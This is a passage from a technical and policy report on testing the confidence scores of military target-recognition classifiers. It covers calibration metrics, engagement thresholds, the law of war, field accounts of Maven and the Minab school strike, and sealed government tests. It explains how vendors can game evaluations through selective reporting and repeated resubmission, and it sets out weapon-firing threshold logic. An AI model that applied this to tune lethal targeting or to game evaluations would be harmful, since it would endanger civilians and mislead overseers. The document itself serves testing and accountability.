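In a hypothetical example, a classifier reports the probability that the object is a launcher for each of 1,000 detections, and the weapon engages when that probability is 0.99 or higher. The classifier is overconfident by 0.19 in two groups totaling 520 detections. It is calibrated on the remaining 480, all of which fall below the threshold.

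| | 20 detections at 0.99 | 500 detections at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are launchers | 80% | 51% |
| Contribution to ECE | 0.0038 | 0.095 |
| Contribution to the Brier score | 0.0007 | 0.018 |
| Wrong strikes | 4 (0.2 expected) | 0 |

Correcting the group at 0.70 would cut the ECE from 0.099 to 0.004 but would not prevent any of the four wrong strikes. Those strikes count as the equivalent of 396 missed launchers, whereas sparing all 20 objects would have meant missing 16.

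ECE does limit this harm, but on a scale that is easy to misread. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) scales the harms of the two errors to add up to 1, and proves that the avoidable harm from trusting the confidences, averaged over all cases, is never more than the ECE. After the developer corrects the group at 0.70, the avoidable harm is 380 missed launchers over 1,000 detections. One unit on the paper's scale equals 100 missed launchers, so this is 0.0038 per detection, exactly the ECE. A buyer who accepts an ECE of 0.01 therefore accepts avoidable harm equal to up to about ten wrong strikes per 1,000 detections.

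ECE misses the problem only because it averages these 20 launcher detections with 980 others. Twenty detections are enough to reveal it, because if 99 percent of such labels were correct, four or more errors in 20 would occur in about one test in 23,000. A check of tail calibration for the launcher label would expose the failure.

### Scores that weight the thresholds in use

Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a decision in which a wrong strike costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a theorem from 1989 showing that practically every proper scoring rule adds up these costs over all thresholds, with some weight on each. The Brier score weights them equally. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the derivation. An operator who trusts a confidence of c would strike the object at every threshold below c.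 If the object is a truck, the total cost, doubled by convention, is

∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = c²

If it is a launcher, the operator misses it at every threshold above c, and the same calculation gives (1 − c)². These are the Brier score's values for the two cases.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so overconfidence of 0.19 adds 0.036 per detection both at a confidence of 0.70, where the weapon never fires, and at 0.99. The harmless group in the table adds 25 times as much only because it has 25 times as many detections. Log loss uses the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes grows without limit near 0 and 1. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 101 at both 0.99 and 0.01, although nobody would fire at an object with a 1 percent chance of being a launcher. Accuracy corresponds to a single threshold of 0.5, where both kinds of error are treated as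 equally bad. When Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

Flores and colleagues propose restricting the average to thresholds that someone might use. To do this for the Brier score with a range of 0.95 to 0.995, testers raise every confidence below 0.95 to 0.95, lower every confidence above 0.995 to 0.995, and compute the score as usual. The result is the average loss over that range, apart from constants that are the same for all classifiers tested on the same cases. The error at 0.99 still counts, but the error at 0.70 no longer does, because 0.70 and 0.51 both become 0.95.

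Net benefit looks at a single threshold t. With n detections in total,

net benefit = (launchers struck / n) − (wrong strikes / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.99, each wrong strike offsets 99 correct strikes on launchers, so the 20 strikes in the table have a net benefit of 0.016 − 0.396 = −0.38. Medical researchers compare a model's net benefit with that of two defaults, treating everyone and treating no one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a study of screening for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as clinically useful only when it beats both. Never firing has a net benefit of zero, so using this classifier is worse than never firing.

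A negative net benefit means that the share of correct strikes is below the threshold. A calibrated classifier would be right at least as often as the threshold, so a clearly negative result proves overconfidence above it. A positive result is weaker evidence, because an overconfident classifier can also produce one. If 99.2 percent of labels reported at 0.999 confidence are correct, net benefit at a threshold of 0.99 is positive, although errors are eight times as common as the reported confidence implies.

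### Guarantees for a range of decisions

A buyer may not know in advance which decisions people will base on the confidences. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define decision calibration for a chosen set of cost tables and decision rules. For each combination, the average cost that the softmax values predict must equal the average cost that users actually incur:

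average of Σₖ pₖ × cost(k, action) = average of cost(true class, action)

This gives users two guarantees: they cannot do better with another rule from the set than by trusting the probabilities, and they know their average loss in advance. The commander in the table lacked the second guarantee and made four wrong strikes after expecting 0.2. In an experiment with photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, Zhao and colleagues found that the actual loss from treatment decisions was generally much greater than the predicted loss. After their recalibration, the two almost matched.

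They also proved that calibrated confidence in the reported label gives these guarantees only to users for whom every wrong label is equally bad and answering "I don't know" carries a fixed penalty. Someone choosing whether to fire is not such a user, because mistaking a bus for a launcher is far worse than the reverse. The guarantees also concern averages over many cases, so they can't show that a particular strike was justified.

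Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any user could gain on average by recalibrating the predictions, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If CDL is small, anyone can act on the confidences without losing much. Gopalan and Hu point out that the range from 0 to 1 only fixes the unit, so a CDL of 0.01 must be interpreted as carefully as an ECE of 0.01.

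The distance to calibration does not give this protection. Rossellini and colleagues show this by adapting the example from Błasiok and colleagues, in which the confidences lie just above and below a single value. Suppose three quarters of the vehicles are launchers, and the program reports a confidence of 0.749 for every launcher and 0.751 for every other vehicle. The distance to calibration is at most 0.001, but a weapon with a threshold of 0.75 strikes every vehicle except the launchers.

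### How many cases the guarantees need

CDL itself cannot be estimated from any finite test. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, using a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose confidences vary continuously between 1/3 and 2/3. Each confidence occurs only once in a test set, so a rule chosen in hindsight can get every case right. The forecaster then appears to have a CDL of at least 1/9, however large the test.

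In 2025 two groups made the problem manageable by limiting the rules that count as alternatives. Rossellini and colleagues allow only rules that preserve the order of the confidences, so that a user who acts at 0.96 also acts at 0.99. They propose the cutoff calibration error, the largest value over all intervals I of

|average of (y − c) over all cases, counting only those with c in I|

where c is the reported probability and y is 1 for a launcher and 0 for anything else. Scaling the costs as before, they prove that no order-preserving rule can beat trusting the confidences by more than twice this error. With 95 percent probability, an estimate from n cases lies within 22.4/√n of the true value. That is 0.22 for 10,000 cases, and shrinking it to 0.0038 would take about 35 million. Because the proof covers every possible population, the typical error will be much smaller.

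*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that testers need about d/ε² cases to estimate the loss to within ε, where d measures how many different patterns of acting and holding fire the allowed rules can produce. For order-preserving rules, d is 1, and for rules that act in up to r separate ranges of confidence, it is 2r. If the alternatives include every smooth adjustment of the confidences, d is infinite and no test is large enough, because a smooth curve can cross the threshold any number of times.

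Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to order-preserving rules on the grounds that nobody carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. That is sensible for weather, but an opponent can create conditions in which the best rule does not preserve order. If decoys tend to receive 0.99 and real launchers 0.96, the best policy is to strike at 0.96 and hold fire at 0.99, which the cutoff guarantee does not cover. Testers who expect decoys should therefore allow rules with at least two separate ranges.

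Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the alternative rules and instead ask users to round the confidences before acting. They compare their measure, soft-binned CDL, with earlier ones:

| Measure | Protection for people who act on the confidences | Error of an estimate from n calibrated cases |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Against all alternative rules | Does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Against order-preserving rules | 1/√n |
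| Smooth calibration error | None, unless one takes its square root | 1/√n, or 1/n^(1/4) for the square root |
| Binned ECE | Against all rules, if users round | 1/n^(1/3) |
| Soft-binned CDL | Against all rules, if users round | (log n)/√n |

The rounding is awkward to use in a weapon. If soft-binned CDL is 0.02, the guarantee requires users to round the reported confidence to a multiple of 1/64, choosing up or down at random so that the average stays the same. A reported confidence of 0.99 becomes 1 with probability 0.36 and 0.984 otherwise. A weapon with a firing threshold of 0.99 would therefore fire on a random 36 percent of such reports. Bairaktari and colleagues say that always rounding down works too, but then the weapon would fire only when the reported confidence was exactly 1.

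Decision calibration is also harder to check when there are many classes. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) proves that, even with only two actions, the number of cases needed for the check grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of outcome dimensions. In their 2024 work on multi-class calibration, Gopalan and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can do this check as the number of classes grows.

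Most of this testing burden comes from protecting users whose decisions nobody has specified. If the buyer names the engagement threshold, testers only have to count how many labels with confidence above it are correct. Showing that at least 99 percent are correct takes the 299 independent, error-free reports calculated earlier, which requires about 15,000 detections if 2 percent of them reach the threshold. The 0.998 threshold from the example with a second look would take about 1,500 error-free reports.

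### Separating civilian from military objects

So far all wrong strikes have had the same cost, but hitting a decoy wastes a missile, whereas hitting a bus kills its passengers. With a separate cost Cₖ for each kind of object that is not a target, striking is better when

Σₖ pₖ × Cₖ < p × C_missed

The same reported confidence can favour striking or holding fire, depending on what else the target might be. Suppose the classifier reports "launcher, 0.97" and missing a launcher is a loss of 1. If the remaining 0.03 is the probability of a decoy, and striking a decoy is a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.06 from striking and 0.97 from holding fire, so the rule favours a strike. If the 0.03 is instead the probability of a bus, and striking a bus is a loss of 99, the expected loss from striking rises to 2.97 and the rule favours holding fire.

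The decision to strike depends on the small probability that the object is protected, which many systems never display. In this example, it must be below about 0.0098 to permit a strike. Testers should therefore check classwise calibration at low probabilities as well. If one in 20 of the vehicles given a bus probability of 0.01 is really a bus, the launcher label could still look nearly calibrated, because errors in the decoy probability might offset errors in the bus probability.

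Test reports should also state the two error rates separately: the share of engagements that hit protected objects and the share of launchers that the system did not engage. A commander can combine the two figures according to how serious each error is on the day, but cannot recover them from a single average.

### The law on doubt and verification

The law of war also treats the two errors differently. Sparing a real launcher may lose a battle but breaks no rule on targeting, while attacking a civilian object can be unlawful. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main duties:

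| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 50 | In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian, treat the person as one |
| 52 | Attack only military objectives; in case of doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, presume that it is not |
| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that the objects of an attack are military objectives, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they are not |

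Article 52 defines a military objective partly by how it is used. A civilian truck carrying rockets can be a lawful target, but its shape may not reveal what it carries. The probability that an object is a launcher is therefore only part of the evidence about whether forces may attack it.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Law of War Manual contains similar duties. Until 2023 the manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, an analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, quotes the old objection that a presumption would require "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war." Even then, the manual prohibited attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds.

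The July 2023 revision reversed this position. According to Lawfare, decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This wording is broader than Article 52's because it covers every kind of object. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* notes that the revision also added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets. In announcing the change, the Department of Defense referred to commanders' "good-faith assessments" of the information they have at the time.

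Neither the protocol nor the manual gives a probability at which doubt ends. *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, another Lieber Institute analysis, criticizes the manual for not explaining what "quantum of information" overcomes the presumption. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the new presumption was a mistake and could endanger both civilians and warfighters.

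### Can a number express doubt?

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that any weapon that compares confidence with a cutoff already has one. Writing it down lets lawyers see that a cutoff of 0.95 accepts one wrong strike in 20 at that confidence, and object if they find this too many. Testers can also refute a claim that the classifier is right 99 percent of the time by finding four errors in 20 labels, but no experiment can refute a claim that it is "reasonably certain".

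However, the duty to verify depends on what else the attacker could do. Even at a probability of 0.99, firing may be unlawful if a drone overhead could identify the vehicle in another minute. The calculation can include the drawbacks of a second look, as it did above, but then the threshold changes with every situation and no single number can represent the duty.

Classifier confidence also leaves out much of what a commander knows. It describes how often labels are correct across many similar images, but the law requires the commander to judge one object using all the available information. An officer who has just learned that buses are evacuating a village along the same road should be less than 99% confident that an object labeled "launcher, 0.99" is a launcher.

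A more serious objection is that a high C_missed can lower the threshold too far. If a launcher is about to fire on a city, missing it might be as bad as destroying a civilian bus. Equal costs put the threshold at 0.5, so the rule would permit a strike on an object that has nearly an even chance of being a bus. Commanders may legally weigh military advantage against incidental harm to civilians near a target, but they may not attack civilians themselves, however large the advantage. One could reply that a reasonable commander accepts more doubt when a missile is about to launch, but a cost ratio places no limit on how much.

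A fixed minimum threshold would address much of this objection. The system could engage only when its confidence exceeded both this minimum, which no military advantage could lower, and the threshold calculated from the consequences of errors. Exceeding the minimum would not make an engagement lawful, and the commander would still have to verify the target and consider other information. In this limited role, a numerical threshold seems more useful than harmful, although operators under time pressure might come to treat passing it as permission to fire.

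### Who should set the costs

Developers are poorly placed to decide how much weight each kind of error should get, since they usually train a classifier without knowing how each user will apply it. Commanders know more about the situation and already make related choices through rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes as directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. Just Security explains that the short cards soldiers carry come from much longer rules in an operations order, which sets out the commander's view of the enemy threat and of civilian considerations.

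However, a commander whose troops are within range of a launcher feels the consequences of missing it more directly than those of a wrong strike, which harms strangers. This is a reason for a defence ministry, with legal advice, to set a minimum threshold that commanders can raise but not lower. That safeguard depends on the institutions behind it, and Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon under Secretary Pete Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm.

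Commands judge the harm of errors differently, and a change of government can change those judgments, so testers should expect one classifier to serve several thresholds. Averaging the thresholds can neglect a command with unusual needs. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) studies how to train for several users at once. Its method bases the weight at each threshold on the user who cares most about it, which gives a better worst-case guarantee than equal or average weights. In two synthetic experiments, the trained models were not uniformly better, so the guarantee cannot replace testing at each threshold a command intends to use.

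## Observations from field trials and operations

Field trials and operations involve real weather, terrain and opponents, but public accounts almost never include the classifier's reported confidence. A 2021 US Air Force test is an exception.

### The Air Force test of 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target recognition program that performed well under perfect conditions, with a sensor viewing the ground at a slant to find a single surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine listed the story in its December 2021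 news summary.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed in what Defense One calls "a subtle tweak", so the angle alone may not explain the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. It is unclear from the account whether 90 percent was the average confidence over all detections or a typical value.

Defense One gives no sample size, but even a tiny test could have exposed an error this large. If each label had a 90 percent chance of being right, four independent detections would yield at most one correct label only about once in 270 tests. Four detections would give only a very rough estimate of the gap, however, because one correct label in four is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 1 to 81 percent.

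Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports the 25 percent figure as accuracy "in real conditions", although Defense One describes a test on data from two sensors. The test is good evidence that a military classifier can be badly overconfident after its inputs change, but the evidence comes from one program and one official's round numbers.

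### Maven's accuracy in the field

Most other publicly available figures concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps plan strikes. Image classifiers are only part of its software.

Early reports of Maven's accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a figure of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*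 (2026), adds that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. This drop is consistent with the radar experiments in which networks relied on the background.

The best-known comparison with soldiers comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The Kyiv Independent summarises it as follows:

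| | Tanks correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Soldiers | 84% |
| Maven | close to 60% |
| Maven in snow | 30% |

Livingstone gives nearly the same numbers, but for objects in general and for bad weather or poor visibility instead of snow. Neither article says how many images the comparison used or whether the soldiers and Maven were given the same ones.

These figures cannot show whether Maven was calibrated, because neither article gives the confidence Maven reported. "Correctly identified" may also mean the share of tanks that Maven found, whereas calibration concerns the share of its "tank" labels that were right. These shares can differ greatly. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. If each square kilometre also contained one real target and Maven found every one, only one in eleven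 of its detections would have been right.

The classifiers also changed quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022, and that the Americans gathered new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. Retraining may have improved accuracy, but it produced a new classifier whose confidence scores nobody had yet checked in the field.

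More recent statements contain even fewer numbers. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an Army intelligence official who said in November that automated target recognition had "really earned its place". The official described the work it saves analysts but gave no error rate.

Field exercises can provide better evidence because the organisers know where the targets are. The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises have served as operational tests of the Maven Smart System, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. In the first exercise, held in late 2020, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in satellite imagery and the system passed the data to a Marine missile system, C4ISRNET reports. The tank stood in the open, which made the task easy. In a war against an opponent with decoys, labelling an inflatable as a tank would be an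 error, although the exercise counted it as a success.

### Drones that recognise targets

Ukrainian companies build drones that can recognise and follow a target, which helps when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Ihor Matviyuk, director of one such company, Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Matviyuk thinks it works well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies Livingstone spoke to have a human operator make the final decision to strike.

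Matviyuk's estimate describes missed targets, not how often the drones' labels are right. Manson says automatic target recognition also "has not been successful" on the US drones described in the book, although the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson partly blames late delivery and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

### The Minab school strike

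On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed the site as military.

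Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the Minab school strike that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. They described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and overreliance on the Maven Smart System. Staff had entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a first-day target. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, reports that officials also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Former military officials cited by Livingstone blamed people rather than AI.

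Palantir told Bloomberg there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it is not responsible for the underlying data. A Pentagon spokesperson said in September that the incident remained under investigation and declined to say more. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. In late October the inquiry was still unpublished, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved.

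None of these accounts includes a classifier's confidence score for the school, so the strike is not evidence that any classifier was miscalibrated. Even a calibrated image classifier might not have prevented the strike, because a label of "building" with 0.98 confidence can be correct whether the building holds soldiers or pupils. The officials' account suggests that some users' trust in Maven was poorly calibrated, because they relied on it for a check that it apparently did not perform.

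### Why operations rarely yield calibration data

An operational detection can contribute to a calibration estimate only if somebody later learns what the object was. That may happen when forces strike it, fly past again or capture the ground. If an operator rejects a detection, forces usually have little reason to go back, and a vehicle may have driven away by the time they do.

Damage assessments can also be wrong. A burned truck may look like a burned launcher from above, and assessors who know what the crew thought it was hitting may see what they expect. No public figures seem to exist for how often assessments misidentify the target.

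The correct label for a detection sometimes remains in dispute. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a vehicle that Maven detected after human observers had missed it during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. US helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. A label of "vehicle" would be correct whoever is right about the men, but nobody outside the military could confidently score a label of "enemy vehicle".

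Counts of civilian deaths cannot show whether a classifier's confidence is calibrated. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars data from Somalia for the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. But President Trump had designated part of the country an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the deaths could have risen for reasons unrelated to a classifier.

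A classifier's confidence scores may be lost before anyone can check their calibration. When Maven's developers wanted data for a submarine-hunting algorithm, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 aircraft were wiped after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy*. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys any data it has not transmitted.

Even a complete log can make a classifier appear almost perfect if it counts every accepted label as correct. Kraus quotes an officer describing how he approved Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The pace of recent operations makes this problem more likely. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, count 13,000 strikes in 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day. Torpey reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team, which might have investigated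 mistakes, had shrunk from ten people to one.

### What happens if testers check only engaged targets

Suppose a classifier reports "launcher, 0.90" for 1,000 objects, of which only 700 are launchers. An operator examines each one using other intelligence and approves 90 percent of the real launchers but only 20 percent of the other objects. The force engages every approved object and later learns what each one was:

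| | Launchers | Other objects | Total | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 630 | 60 | 690 | 91% |
| Rejected | 70 | 240 | 310 | 23% |
| All detections | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

The classifier is overconfident by 20 percentage points, but a tester who sees only the engaged objects finds that 91 percent were launchers and concludes that the confidence of 0.90 is accurate. If assessors also mistake 20 of the 60 wrongly struck objects for launchers, the apparent share of launchers rises to 94 percent. Collecting ten times as many engagements would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

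The 91 percent fairly measures the classifier and the operator working together, but it is dangerous to use it to argue that the operator is no longer needed. Without the operator's check, the force would strike all 1,000 objects, and wrong strikes would rise from 60 to 300.

The bias arises because operators choose which targets to strike using information that the confidence score does not include. A weapon that automatically engaged everything above 0.90 would not make this selection, so its strikes could give an unbiased estimate of calibration above that threshold, but they would provide no data on lower scores. Investigations of civilian harm tend to have the opposite bias, because they begin with strikes that somebody has reported as mistakes. A tester who used only those cases would make the classifier look worse than it is.

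### Logging and random checks

A useful log would record every detection before an operator responds to it. Each entry needs all the softmax values, the software version, the image, the sensor and viewing angle, and the time and place. The operator's decision and the finding about the object belong in separate fields, with a note of how the finding was reached. "Unknown" must be an allowed answer, or staff will be tempted to guess. The log should also keep detections that the display hides because their confidence is low.

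Logging alone would not reveal what the rejected objects were. For that, the force has to choose some of them at random and take a second look, for instance with another drone pass. In the example, testers might check 50 of the 310 rejected detections and find 11 launchers, or 22 percent. They would then combine the two groups in proportion to their size:

share correct = (690 × 0.91 + 310 × 0.22) / 1,000 = 0.70

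Fifty checks are enough to estimate the share for these 1,000 detections to within about 4 percentage points, if the findings about the engaged objects are correct. A random sample of strikes should therefore also get a more careful assessment, by people who do not know the classifier's label or confidence.

Testers have to choose at random which rejected detections to check, because operators left to pick would probably return to the ones they were already unsure about rejecting. The sampling rate can vary. Testers could check one in five rejected detections near the engagement threshold and one in 50 elsewhere, then count each checked case as five or 50 detections, respectively, when they calculate the result.

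Some checks will fail because the vehicle has gone. Suppose ten of the 50 objects disappear and nine of the other 40 are launchers. The overall share correct is 69 percent if none of the missing ten was a launcher and 75 percent if all of them were. Testers should report that range instead of dropping the missing cases, because launchers may be more likely to move than parked trucks. Both figures are low enough to show that the reported 0.90 is wrong.

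When a report is rare, random checks may yield too few cases to test its confidence. If a force can check 30 "launcher, 0.95" reports a month and the developer retrains the classifier every month, no version will reach the 59 error-free cases needed to show that at least 95 percent are right. Archived images can help, because testers can run each new version on objects they have already identified. Maven's developers did something similar with video recorded before a planned strike. An analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, and the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. A new version will also flag objects that the old one ignored, and someone still has to identify those. The test is fair only if the developer has not trained the classifier on the archived images.

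## Independent tests on data held by the government

When a developer both holds the archived images and runs the test, a buyer can't be sure that the developer kept those images out of training.

### Why a vendor's own figure is weak evidence

A vendor may honestly report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, but the figure may still mean little. The vendor chose the test images, which may show the same vehicles in the same field as the training images, as in MSTAR. It may also have fitted its recalibration on the test images, which usually makes calibration look better on them than on new images.

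The vendor can also choose which result to report. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a network, and in each version 93 percent of the "launcher, 0.95" reports are right. If it checks each version on 400 such reports, the results will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, and the best version will typically score about 95 percent. A vendor that reports only that version will appear to have a calibrated classifier, although the classifier is overconfident by 2 points. The effect is smaller if the vendor tests every version on the same images, because the versions will share many errors.

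None of this has to be deliberate. An engineer who keeps whichever setting scored best on the test images has fitted the classifier to them. Lee and Kim noted this risk in their radar experiments.

A vendor's calibration figure still has some use. A poor figure is believable because the vendor had every reason to report a better one. If the government's result is much worse than the vendor's, the vendor probably tested on easier images or on images it had fitted the classifier to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon lead testing itself instead of relying on vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations.

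### The four datasets in DoD Manual 5000.101

Pentagon policy already provides for data that vendors never see. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on programs trained on labelled examples, which includes image classifiers, and excludes generative AI. It defines four kinds of dataset:

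| Dataset | Does the developer see it? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Training the model, never judging its operational performance |
| Validation | Yes | Checking what the model has learned and tuning its settings |
| Test | Yes | Assessing the trained model's capabilities and limitations |
| Independent test | No | Judging operational performance in familiar and new conditions |

The third kind of dataset could mislead a buyer because developers and government testers share it. A developer can tune a classifier to it, so a calibration figure measured on it deserves little more trust than the vendor's own. The manual's wording adds to the confusion, because a later paragraph tells testers to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. A test plan should always use the full term "independent test dataset".

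The independent set must represent operational conditions and have no instance in common with the other three. The rule against shared instances is weak protection by itself, since two images of one truck taken a degree apart are different instances. A careful plan would keep whole vehicles, sites and days separate. The program manager must appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. Under the manual, testing may also include enlarging the independent set over time so that it covers the conditions of use with statistical significance. The manual doesn't give a number of cases, so each program has to calculate its own from the label and confidence it wants to check.

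The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as metrics for test strategies. It does not list calibration, but programs can add other metrics. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct. Testers can check class-conditional calibration by calculating the precision of the launcher label separately at each level of confidence.

The manual is probably still in force. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists it as one of five manuals under a parent instruction. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no replacement for that instruction between December 2024 and April 2026. This evidence is indirect, so anyone citing the manual in a contract should first check the Department of Defense's official list, *DoW Issuances*.

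### Running a sealed test

In a sealed test, the vendor delivers a frozen model and the government runs it on the independent set. The delivery has to include everything that affects the reported confidence, such as image preprocessing and recalibration. Testers record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so they can later confirm which version they tested. If the classifier will run in compressed form on a drone's small computer, the testers need to run the compressed version. Compression changes the logits slightly, so it can change confidences even when every label stays the same.

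The testers first run the model on a few unclassified images and compare its outputs with the vendor's. This catches installation faults that would otherwise leave the result open to dispute. They then run it on the independent set, using a computer with no outside connection so the software cannot send images to the vendor.

The log should hold the same details as the field log described earlier, plus the true label and which individual vehicle it was. It should also list the vehicles the classifier missed. The softmax values need enough decimal places to distinguish values close to 1, because two places would round 0.9995 to 1.00. When launchers are rare, that difference can determine whether a confidence is justified. The testers should choose the bins, labels and thresholds before the run. If they keep the full log, they can answer later questions without running the model again.

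The vendor might receive only a pass or fail for each requirement. Operators need more detail, such as the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy on each kind of terrain.

### How repeated tests leak information

A vendor whose classifier fails will want to change it and resubmit, and each result reveals something about the sealed data. Suppose the classifier reports "launcher, 0.95" 30 times on the sealed set and is right 24 times, and the gap between confidence and accuracy must be no more than 0.02. If the testers return the gap of 0.15, the vendor can work out that 80 percent of the reports were right and add a rule that changes 0.95 to 0.80 for launchers, which will bring the gap to zero on the second submission.

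If the testers return only "fail", the vendor can lower the confidence by 0.04 each time and will pass on the fifth attempt, at 0.79. Either way, the vendor has recalibrated the classifier on 30 sealed cases without seeing any of them. Those cases are consistent with a true share of correct classifications anywhere from 61 to 92 percent, so the new confidence could still be far off.

Testers can limit the damage by counting how many different versions their feedback could lead to. If they return only pass or fail and stop at the first pass, the vendor learns only that it has failed before making another attempt. Its five versions can then be treated as if they had been fixed in advance, and the testers can limit the total chance of a wrong pass to 5 percent by allowing 1 percent for each.

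More detailed feedback lets the vendor choose a different second version for every possible result, and the testers have to allow for all of them. The table shows how many error-free launcher reports they would need to confirm that at least 95 percent are right:

| Attempts allowed | Feedback after a failure | Error-free reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 59 |
| 5 | "Fail" only | 90 |
| 20 | "Fail" only | 117 |
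| 5 | One of 10 grades | 241 |
| 5 | One of 100 scores | 418 |

These numbers hold whatever strategy the vendor uses. Twenty attempts that return only "fail" require fewer cases than five attempts that each return one of ten grades, so limiting the detail of feedback can matter more than limiting the number of submissions. Vendors still need to know what to fix, and testers can discuss examples from the shared test set without revealing anything about the sealed one.

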